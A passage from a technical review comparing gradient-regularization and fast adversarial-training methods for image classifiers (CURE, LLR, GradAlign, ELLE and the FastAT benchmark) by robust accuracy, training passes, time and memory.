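| CURE, published network | WideResNet | 80.76% | 37.57% |
| CURE, softplus | WideResNet-28-8 | 84.31% | 45.43% |
| CURE, softplus | WideResNet-40-8 | 84.45% | 45.51% |
| TRADES, ReLU | WideResNet-40-8 | 86.25% | 50.84% |
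| TRADES, softplus | WideResNet-40-8 | 88.11% | 50.53% |

The published CURE network appears to differ from the two Croce and Hein tested, since its clean accuracy doesn't match either of them. Retraining raised CURE's robust accuracy by 7.9 points and its clean accuracy by 3.6, so its robustness seems to depend heavily on the training recipe.

Qin and colleagues attribute the improvement of their baselines largely to the learning-rate schedule, but their adversarial training results suggest that the activation function mattered at least as much. Switching from ReLU to softplus on the same architecture added 2.9 points. The remaining 2.4 points of improvement over the published network reflect the combined effect of the schedule, the different architecture and any other changes. For TRADES, softplus changed robustness by only −0.3 points. They also say that their retrained baselines match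 or exceed published results, but the published TRADES WideResNet-34-10 did better, reaching 52.58% under the same attack.

The experiments did not include CURE retrained with ReLUs, so how its 7.9 points split between activation and schedule is unknown. The activation may well have contributed more to CURE than to adversarial training, because CURE, like a gradient penalty, differentiates input gradients, which can work badly with ReLUs.

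Increasing depth from 28 to 40 layers at the same width had a smaller effect, adding 1.0 points for adversarial training, 1.1 for TRADES and 1.7 for LLR, but only 0.1 for CURE. These experiments did not vary width. Croce and Hein's two CURE networks differ by 4.8 points, but this difference does not isolate the effect of width because the larger network is also deeper and had twice the penalty weight.

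Training with the same recipe shrinks LLR's apparent advantages:

| LLR's lead over | Published networks, AutoAttack | Same network and recipe, Multi-Targeted |
|---|---|---|
| CURE | 14.3 points | 7.3 points |
| PGD training | 8.8 points | 3.0 points |

About half of LLR's lead over CURE and two-thirds of its lead over PGD training therefore come from sources other than the penalty. Early stopping or better hyperparameters could still shrink the remaining lead over PGD training. CURE stays 4.3 points behind PGD training even when both use softplus and the same schedule, so better tuning did not close the gap that Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues reported.

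### GradAlign under AutoAttack

Andriushchenko and Flammarion also tested their ResNet-18 networks with AutoAttack. At 8/255, FGSM training reached a robust accuracy of 44.54% with GradAlign and 42.80% with a random start, averaged over five training runs. The standard deviations were 0.24 and 0.58 points, so GradAlign's 1.7-point lead is small but probably real. Its lead under PGD-50-10 was 2.5 points.

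The N-FGSM and SEAT papers report results for GradAlign within half a point of this figure. On comparable networks, GradAlign is also about 11 points more robust than CURE. That gap matters to someone choosing between the two methods, but it is not a fair comparison of their penalties, because GradAlign trains on adversarial images and CURE does not.

At 16/255, GradAlign's accuracy under AutoAttack is 20.56%, about 8 points lower than under PGD-50-10. PGD-10 training seems to lose about as much, so the drop alone is not strong evidence of gradient masking. For PGD-10 training, Abad Rocamora and colleagues measured an AutoAttack accuracy 8.5 points below Andriushchenko and Flammarion's PGD-50-10 figure, though the two figures come from different training runs.

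### The FastAT benchmark

By 2026, many papers had compared fast training methods with different schedules, architectures and attacks. Pan and Yao addressed this by reimplementing 21 methods in one codebase and giving all of them the same conditions:

- **Networks and data:** ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and PreActResNet-18 on Tiny-ImageNet, with no extra or generated images.
- **Optimization:** 100 epochs of stochastic gradient descent with batches of 128, a peak learning rate of 0.1, momentum of 0.9 and weight decay of 0.0005. The learning rate rises once and then falls.
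- **Extras:** random crops and flips, label smoothing of 0.4 and an exponential moving average of the weights with a decay of 0.9995.
- **Selection:** the checkpoint with the best PGD-10 accuracy on held-out training images (1,000 for each CIFAR dataset and 2,000 for Tiny-ImageNet).
- **Testing:** three random seeds, PGD with 10, 20 and 50 steps, AutoAttack, and CR Attack, a newer attack that Pan and Yao helped to develop.

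The next table shows accuracy under AutoAttack for nine of the single-step methods and two baselines, PGD training with and without averaged weights. FGSM-PGI starts each attack from gradient information saved earlier in training.

| Training | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, averaged weights | 50.49% | 26.90% | 19.77% |
| PGD, no averaging | 44.33% | 21.44% | 17.04% |
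| NuAT | 50.10% | 14.41% | 10.20% |
| FGSM-PGI | 49.89% | 26.29% | 19.55% |
| GAT | 49.15% | 22.06% | 11.33% |
| GradAlign | 47.99% | 25.37% | 17.87% |
| N-FGSM | 47.77% | 24.86% | 18.79% |
| ZeroGrad | 45.94% | 25.00% | 18.15% |
| FGSM with random start | 43.09% | 21.42% | 16.33% |
| FGSM | 37.28% | 16.62% | 14.87% |
| ELLE | 32.46% | 21.21% | 18.81% |

GradAlign ranks eleventh of 21 on CIFAR-10, eighth on CIFAR-100 and twelfth of 20 on Tiny-ImageNet, where the benchmark has no result for AAER. It trails PGD training with averaged weights by 2.5, 1.5 and 1.9 points on the three datasets, respectively. It leads N-FGSM by 0.2 points on CIFAR-10 and 0.5 on CIFAR-100, both less than the variation between runs, but trails it by 0.9 points on Tiny-ImageNet.

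ELLE's rank varies more across datasets. It is last on CIFAR-10, where at least one run probably collapsed, seventeenth on CIFAR-100, and seventh on Tiny-ImageNet, the hardest dataset. Its standard deviation there was only 0.21 points, and it matched N-FGSM. ELLE can still be useful, but a user would have to check each run for a collapse.

FGSM-PGI and three related methods that start the attack from a shared, reusable perturbation ranked above GradAlign on all three datasets, as did LIET. This suggests that improving the starting point of the single-step attack now works better than penalizing misaligned gradients. Penalties on the logits give less predictable results. NuAT came second on CIFAR-10 but last on both datasets with more classes, which fits Teymourian and colleagues' finding that NuAT's usual penalty weight is too large for those datasets.

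Pan and Yao conclude that well-designed single-step methods can match or surpass multi-step training. "Match" is fair, since the best single-step method was 0.4 points behind PGD with averaged weights on CIFAR-10 and 0.3 behind on CIFAR-100. The evidence for "surpass" is weak, since only LIET on Tiny-ImageNet was ahead, and its 0.1-point lead is within the variation between runs. PGD without averaging is much easier to beat, because averaging alone added 6.2 points on CIFAR-10, more than the difference between PGD training and most of the single-step methods. A paper that averaged the weights only for its own method could therefore report a large gain that came from averaging.

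The choice of attack also changes the ranking. Under PGD-50 on CIFAR-10, LIET is 1.8 points ahead of PGD training with averaged weights, but under AutoAttack it is 0.5 behind. SSAT, which adapts the size of its single step, falls from 51.46% to 38.33%. However, accuracy under AutoAttack and CR Attack differs by at most 0.7 points for every method except ELLE on CIFAR-10 and NuAT on CIFAR-100. In both exceptions, AutoAttack was stronger and the results varied greatly between runs.

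Settings shared by every method can still suit some methods better than others. Pan and Yao argue that label smoothing and weight averaging give no method an advantage because every method uses them, but label smoothing may have put ELLE at a disadvantage. Pan and Yao also co-developed LIET and the three methods with shared perturbations, and their recipe may favor the kind of method they know best.

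The benchmark omits CURE, LLR and SEAT. Every method in it trains on adversarial images in some form, so the results show how much a linearity penalty adds to FGSM training, but not whether such a penalty could replace adversarial training.

### The leaderboard and LLR's ImageNet result

LLR's 2019 result on CIFAR-10 is about average among the RobustBench entries that Bunzel counted in 2026. CURE's larger network is 15 points below that average, and the leading entry is 22 points above LLR.

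Much of that lead comes from data and scale. Pan and Yao note that the leading models increasingly rely on hundreds of millions of generated images, citing *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) as an example. Extra data helps small networks too. A PreActResNet-18 on the leaderboard reached 58.50% with 100 million generated images, 8 points more than the best ResNet-18 in the FastAT benchmark, which bans such data. Pan and Yao also warn that generated images may resemble the test images closely enough to inflate the scores.

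The 47% robust accuracy reported for LLR on ImageNet at 4/255 has been tested much less than its CIFAR-10 result. The only ImageNet network that Croce and Hein evaluated against ℓ∞ attacks is an adversarially trained ResNet-50 from another team. The closest independent test is by Yang and colleagues, who reimplemented LLR on nine broad ImageNet classes, probably with too weak a penalty.

The ResNet-50 results suggest roughly how far AutoAttack might lower LLR's accuracy. The ResNet-50's accuracy was 32.0% under an untargeted DLR attack, 27.7% under the targeted version and 27.6% under the whole ensemble. Qin and colleagues measured LLR's 47% with an untargeted attack on logit differences. If a targeted attack lowered that by the same 4.3 points, about 43% would remain. On CIFAR-10, switching from an untargeted to a targeted attack lowered LLR's accuracy by only about 2 points, and the same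 drop here would leave 45%. Either figure would still exceed the 39.7% that the adversarially trained baseline in the same paper reached under the weaker, untargeted attack.

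## What the regularizers cost to train

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues presented CURE as a way to get the robustness of adversarial training with less computation, and Qin and colleagues presented LLR the same way. Each penalty adds computation to every weight update, mostly through double backpropagation, so the savings depend on how much it adds and on which form of adversarial training it replaces.

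### What double backpropagation adds

An ordinary weight update takes two passes through the network, a forward pass to compute the loss and a backward pass to compute its gradient with respect to the weights. A penalty on the input gradient doubles this to four. The first two passes compute the loss and then its gradient with respect to the input pixels, which determines the penalty. Computing the penalty's gradient with respect to the weights then requires backpropagating through both passes, first from the pixels to the loss and then back through the network.

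The regularizers also increase memory use, because backpropagating through the input gradient requires the GPU to keep intermediate values from the backward pass as well as the forward pass. PGD training avoids this because each attack step needs only the perturbation from the previous step, so the GPU can discard that step's intermediate values.

In *A Closer Look at Double Backpropagation*, Etmann (2019) derived the update rules for a broad class of such penalties. Some of them use the gradient of every class score instead of the gradient of the loss, which repeats the work for each class, ten times on CIFAR-10 and a thousand times on ImageNet. For ReLU networks, Etmann reduced the computation for one of these penalties by roughly a third. A ReLU's slope doesn't change when its input changes slightly, so one of the three sweeps per class contributes nothing. CURE, LLR and GradAlign use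 the gradient of the loss, so their computation does not grow with the number of classes.

The plain gradient penalty is predicted to double training time, and the measured increases are larger. Ross and Doshi-Velez measured slightly more than twice the time per batch of ordinary training, and closer to three times for their adversarial training. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues measured about 2.5 times in 2024. In Finlay and Oberman's CIFAR-10 runs, the finite-difference version took 2.5 times as long as ordinary training. They found it about 50% faster than double backpropagation, so double backpropagation must have taken more than three times as long as ordinary training.

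"Scaleable input gradient regularization for adversarial robustness" concluded in 2019 that double backpropagation did not scale to large networks, but a 2024 result with Swin-B has since contradicted this. The 2019 paper used finite differences instead and trained ImageNet models in 33 hours on four consumer GPUs, 50% longer than ordinary training.

### Passes per update

The table counts sweeps for each method. As before, one forward and one backward sweep make one pass. The counts are for an implementation that reuses gradients where it can.

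| Training | Sweeps to compute the objective | Sweeps to differentiate it | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| FGSM | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| PGD-2 | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| PGD-4 | 9 | 1 | 5 |
| PGD-10 | 21 | 1 | 11 |
| Gradient penalty, double backpropagation | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Gradient penalty, finite difference | 3 | 2 | 2.5 |
| CURE | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| LLR, 2 search steps | 7 | 3 | 5 |
| GradAlign | 5 | 5 | 5 |
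| ELLE | 6 | 4 | 5 |

CURE computes the input gradient at two points and differentiates through both. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues count this as 2 backward passes, compared with around 10 for a strong attack. Neither figure includes the weight update, where CURE's double backpropagation happens. With the update included, CURE takes 4 passes and adversarial training with the strong attack takes about 11. The seven-step adversarial training that produced the accuracies they compare CURE with takes 8.

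LLR computes the gradient at the clean image (two sweeps), takes two more sweeps per search step, and runs a forward sweep at the point the search finds. The update then backpropagates through the clean gradient and the last forward sweep. With M search steps, the total is 2M + 6 sweeps, or M + 3 forward-backward passes. The LLR networks that reached 51.13% and 52.81% on CIFAR-10 used 10 and 15 search steps, or 13 and 18 passes, which is more than PGD-10 training needs. Andriushchenko and Flammarion describe LLR as comparable to PGD training in computation.

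GradAlign computes gradients at the image and at a random point, plus the loss at the FGSM image, and differentiates through all of it. ELLE avoids double backpropagation, but it runs three extra images forward and backward through the network, so it needs the same number of passes as GradAlign.

### LLR's fivefold speed-up

On ImageNet, Qin and colleagues trained their LLR network in 7 hours on 128 TPUv3 cores, while adversarial training took 36 hours, about 5.1 times as long. They report 110 epochs for both, but their appendix gives 100 for LLR, which would make the ratio per epoch 4.7. LLR used 2 search steps and adversarial training used 30 attack steps, so the table's method of counting gives 5 passes against 31. That ratio of 6.2 is a little higher than the measured one but fairly close to it.

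Nearly all of this saving comes from the 30 steps used in adversarial training. At 36 hours for 31 passes, ten-step training would take about 13 hours and four-step training about 6, slightly less than LLR. The LLR paper did not test whether so few steps would have been enough for its ImageNet network. Its CIFAR-10 runs suggest that they might have been, since going from 4 steps to 16 added only 0.23 points of robust accuracy. The adversarially trained Swin-B of 2024 used three steps at the same ImageNet perturbation budget.

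LLR's 7.3-point lead in robust accuracy over that 30-step baseline does not depend on this arithmetic, so accuracy is a stronger argument for LLR on ImageNet than speed.

On CIFAR-10, the same paper allows a comparison at equal cost. Two-step LLR and four-step adversarial training both take 5 passes:

| Training | Network | Clean | Multi-Targeted |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLR, 2 search steps | WideResNet-28-8 | 90.46% | 44.50% |
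| Adversarial, 4 steps | WideResNet-28-10 | 87.70% | 45.91% |

The adversarially trained network is wider and has about 1.5 times as many weights, so each pass is slower. The LLR network is slightly less robust, possibly because it is smaller, and 2.8 points more accurate on clean images. This is a reasonable result for LLR, but the saving in training is far less than fivefold.

### Whether two-step adversarial training works

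The natural low-compute baseline for LLR is adversarial training with the same number of steps. Qin and colleagues found that it had 0.0% accuracy under the Multi-Targeted attack on both WideResNets they tried. But Andriushchenko and Flammarion trained a ResNet-18 with two-step adversarial training at the same perturbation budget and got 48.43% accuracy under PGD-50-10, with a standard deviation of 0.40 points over five seeds.

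They suggest two reasons for the difference. Their learning rate rose and fell within 30 epochs, which can act like early stopping, whereas Qin and colleagues trained for 110 epochs and kept the rate at 0.1 for the first 100. Their attack also updated the perturbation using the sign of the gradient, while Qin and colleagues used Adam.

Step size is a third factor, which Andriushchenko and Flammarion raise mainly to explain a weak three-step baseline in *You Only Propagate Once* (2019), which had 32.51% robust accuracy. Their own two-step results varied with it:

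| Two-step attack in training | PGD-50-10 |
|---|---|
| Random start, step size ε/2 | 45.06% |
| Random start, step size ε | 48.07% |
| No random start, step size ε/2 | 48.43% |

Step size may also matter for Qin and colleagues' result. For their main CIFAR-10 networks they used Adam with a step size of 0.1, about three times the perturbation limit ε of 8/255. Adam's first step moves nearly every pixel by the full step size, whatever the size of the gradient, and clipping then leaves those pixels at +ε or −ε, wherever they started. If the two-step runs used the same setting, their first step was equivalent to FGSM with a random start and a step of at least 2ε, and training with that method collapsed in *Fast is better than free*. The second step could correct the first only at pixels where the gradient had changed enough to outweigh the earlier gradient in Adam's running average.

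Nobody has changed these factors one at a time on Qin and colleagues' networks, so the cause is still unknown. The two findings are compatible because two-step training can collapse at 8/255 but doesn't with a suitable recipe. LLR's result still shows that its penalty can stabilize training in a setup where two-step adversarial training failed. That is useful, but by pass count LLR takes more computation than a well-tuned two-step baseline, with 5 passes compared to 3.

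GradAlign also compares poorly with PGD-2 at 8/255, where PGD-2 was 0.9 points more robust and took 3 passes instead of 5. GradAlign compares better at 16/255, where PGD-2 collapsed in some runs. PGD-10 was 4.4 points more robust than GradAlign there but took more than twice as many passes. Andriushchenko and Flammarion did not test PGD with three or four steps, which might have closed much of that gap with no more passes than GradAlign.

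### CURE's fine-tuning and the training before it

CURE's 20 epochs of fine-tuning exclude the training of the network it starts from, so they understate its compute relative to adversarial training from scratch. Multiplying passes per update by epochs gives a rough total of 4 × 20 = 80 for the fine-tuning alone. For Andriushchenko and Flammarion's 30-epoch runs, the totals are 60 for FGSM with a random start, 90 for PGD-2, 150 for GradAlign and 330 for PGD-10.

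CURE's fine-tuning alone takes more computation than an entire run of FGSM training with a random start. That run reached 45.10% accuracy under PGD-50-10 on a ResNet-18, compared with 36.3% for CURE under the weaker PGD-20. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues do not report the length of the ordinary training before fine-tuning, but if it took 100 epochs, CURE's total would be 180. Someone who already has a suitable network can leave out that training, but can also fine-tune the network adversarially. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues did this for 20 epochs when they measured how adversarial images change curvature, so the shorter schedule is not an advantage specific to CURE.

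### Measured times in the FastAT benchmark

Pan and Yao recorded training time and peak GPU memory for every method in their 2026 benchmark. They don't state which GPU they used or how many PGD steps they ran, so the ratios between methods are more informative than the absolute times.

| Training | CIFAR-10 time | CIFAR-10 memory | Tiny-ImageNet time | Tiny-ImageNet memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
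| FGSM | 33 min | 1.39 GB | 2.3 h | 4.56 GB |
| N-FGSM | 32 min | 1.39 GB | 2.3 h | 4.56 GB |
| LIET | 43 min | 1.40 GB | 3.2 h | 4.61 GB |
| ELLE | 49 min | 2.50 GB | 5.4 h | 8.85 GB |
| GradAlign | 94 min | 2.01 GB | 10.0 h | 6.76 GB |
| PGD, averaged weights | 117 min | 1.39 GB | 7.9 h | 4.56 GB |

On CIFAR-10, GradAlign took 2.8 times as long to train as FGSM, close to the threefold slowdown that Andriushchenko and Flammarion measured on an NVIDIA V100 and to the factor of 2.5 expected from the number of passes. It was 20% faster than PGD training. Times on CIFAR-100 were almost the same. On Tiny-ImageNet, however, GradAlign took 4.4 times as long as FGSM and 26% longer than PGD training. PGD training was also 1.9 points more robust there under AutoAttack.

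Pan and Yao blame the larger images, but resolution alone is unlikely to be the reason, since Andriushchenko and Flammarion also measured a roughly threefold slowdown on ImageNet, whose images are larger still. The benchmark's implementation or its hardware may run double backpropagation inefficiently on this network.

PGD training took 3.5 times as long as FGSM training on both datasets. Based on the number of gradient computations, it should take 4 times as long with seven steps and 5.5 times as long with ten, so the PGD baseline probably used fewer than ten steps. GradAlign's training time would compare better with that of a ten-step baseline.

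ELLE needs as many passes as GradAlign but took about half as long. On CIFAR-10 it took 50% longer than FGSM, whereas Abad Rocamora and colleagues reported 25%. ELLE is probably this fast because its extra images can go through the network together in one large batch, and small images leave a GPU with spare capacity. Tiny-ImageNet's larger images leave less of it spare, and there ELLE took 2.4 times as long as FGSM, close to the 2.5 expected from the pass count.

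ELLE also used more memory than GradAlign. It used 80% more than FGSM on CIFAR-10 and 94% more on Tiny-ImageNet. ELLE saved time by avoiding double backpropagation, but it did not save memory, because the GPU has to hold the intermediate values for four images per training image.

N-FGSM and weight averaging don't need a regularization penalty. N-FGSM took no longer than plain FGSM, and its robust accuracy was close to GradAlign's on all three datasets. Weight averaging added about one minute to a two-hour PGD training run on CIFAR-10 and raised accuracy under AutoAttack by 6.2 points.

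### Tuning runs and smaller batches

Reported training times cover one run with the final settings and leave out the search for the penalty weights. Qin and colleagues chose LLR's two weights with a sweep whose size they do not report, and used different values for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Each ImageNet run took 7 hours, 29 fewer than 30-step adversarial training, so the time saved is enough for about four more runs. Trying every combination of three values for each weight would take nine full-length runs, or 63 hours.

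GradAlign leaves less room for tuning. In the FastAT benchmark, it saved 24 minutes over PGD training on CIFAR-10, but each additional tuning run takes 94 minutes, and the best regularization weight differs widely between datasets.

The other penalties can be harder to tune. When Andriushchenko and Flammarion added CURE's penalty to FGSM training, the best weight from their grid search was 700 at 8/255 and 20,000 at 16/255. For a penalty on the squared gradient length, the best weights were 1,000 and 2,000. PGD training also needs tuning, as the dispute over two steps shows, but its settings are the number and size of the steps, which any method with a multi-step search also has.

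GradAlign also needs more memory, which a slowdown factor does not measure. To fit it on GPUs with 32 GB, Andriushchenko and Flammarion cut their ImageNet batches from 224 to 180 images in the second stage of training and from 128 to 100 in the third. Smaller batches use the GPU less efficiently and mean about a quarter more weight updates per epoch. They also weaken the ImageNet comparison, because the GradAlign and FGSM networks differed in batch size as well as in the penalty.
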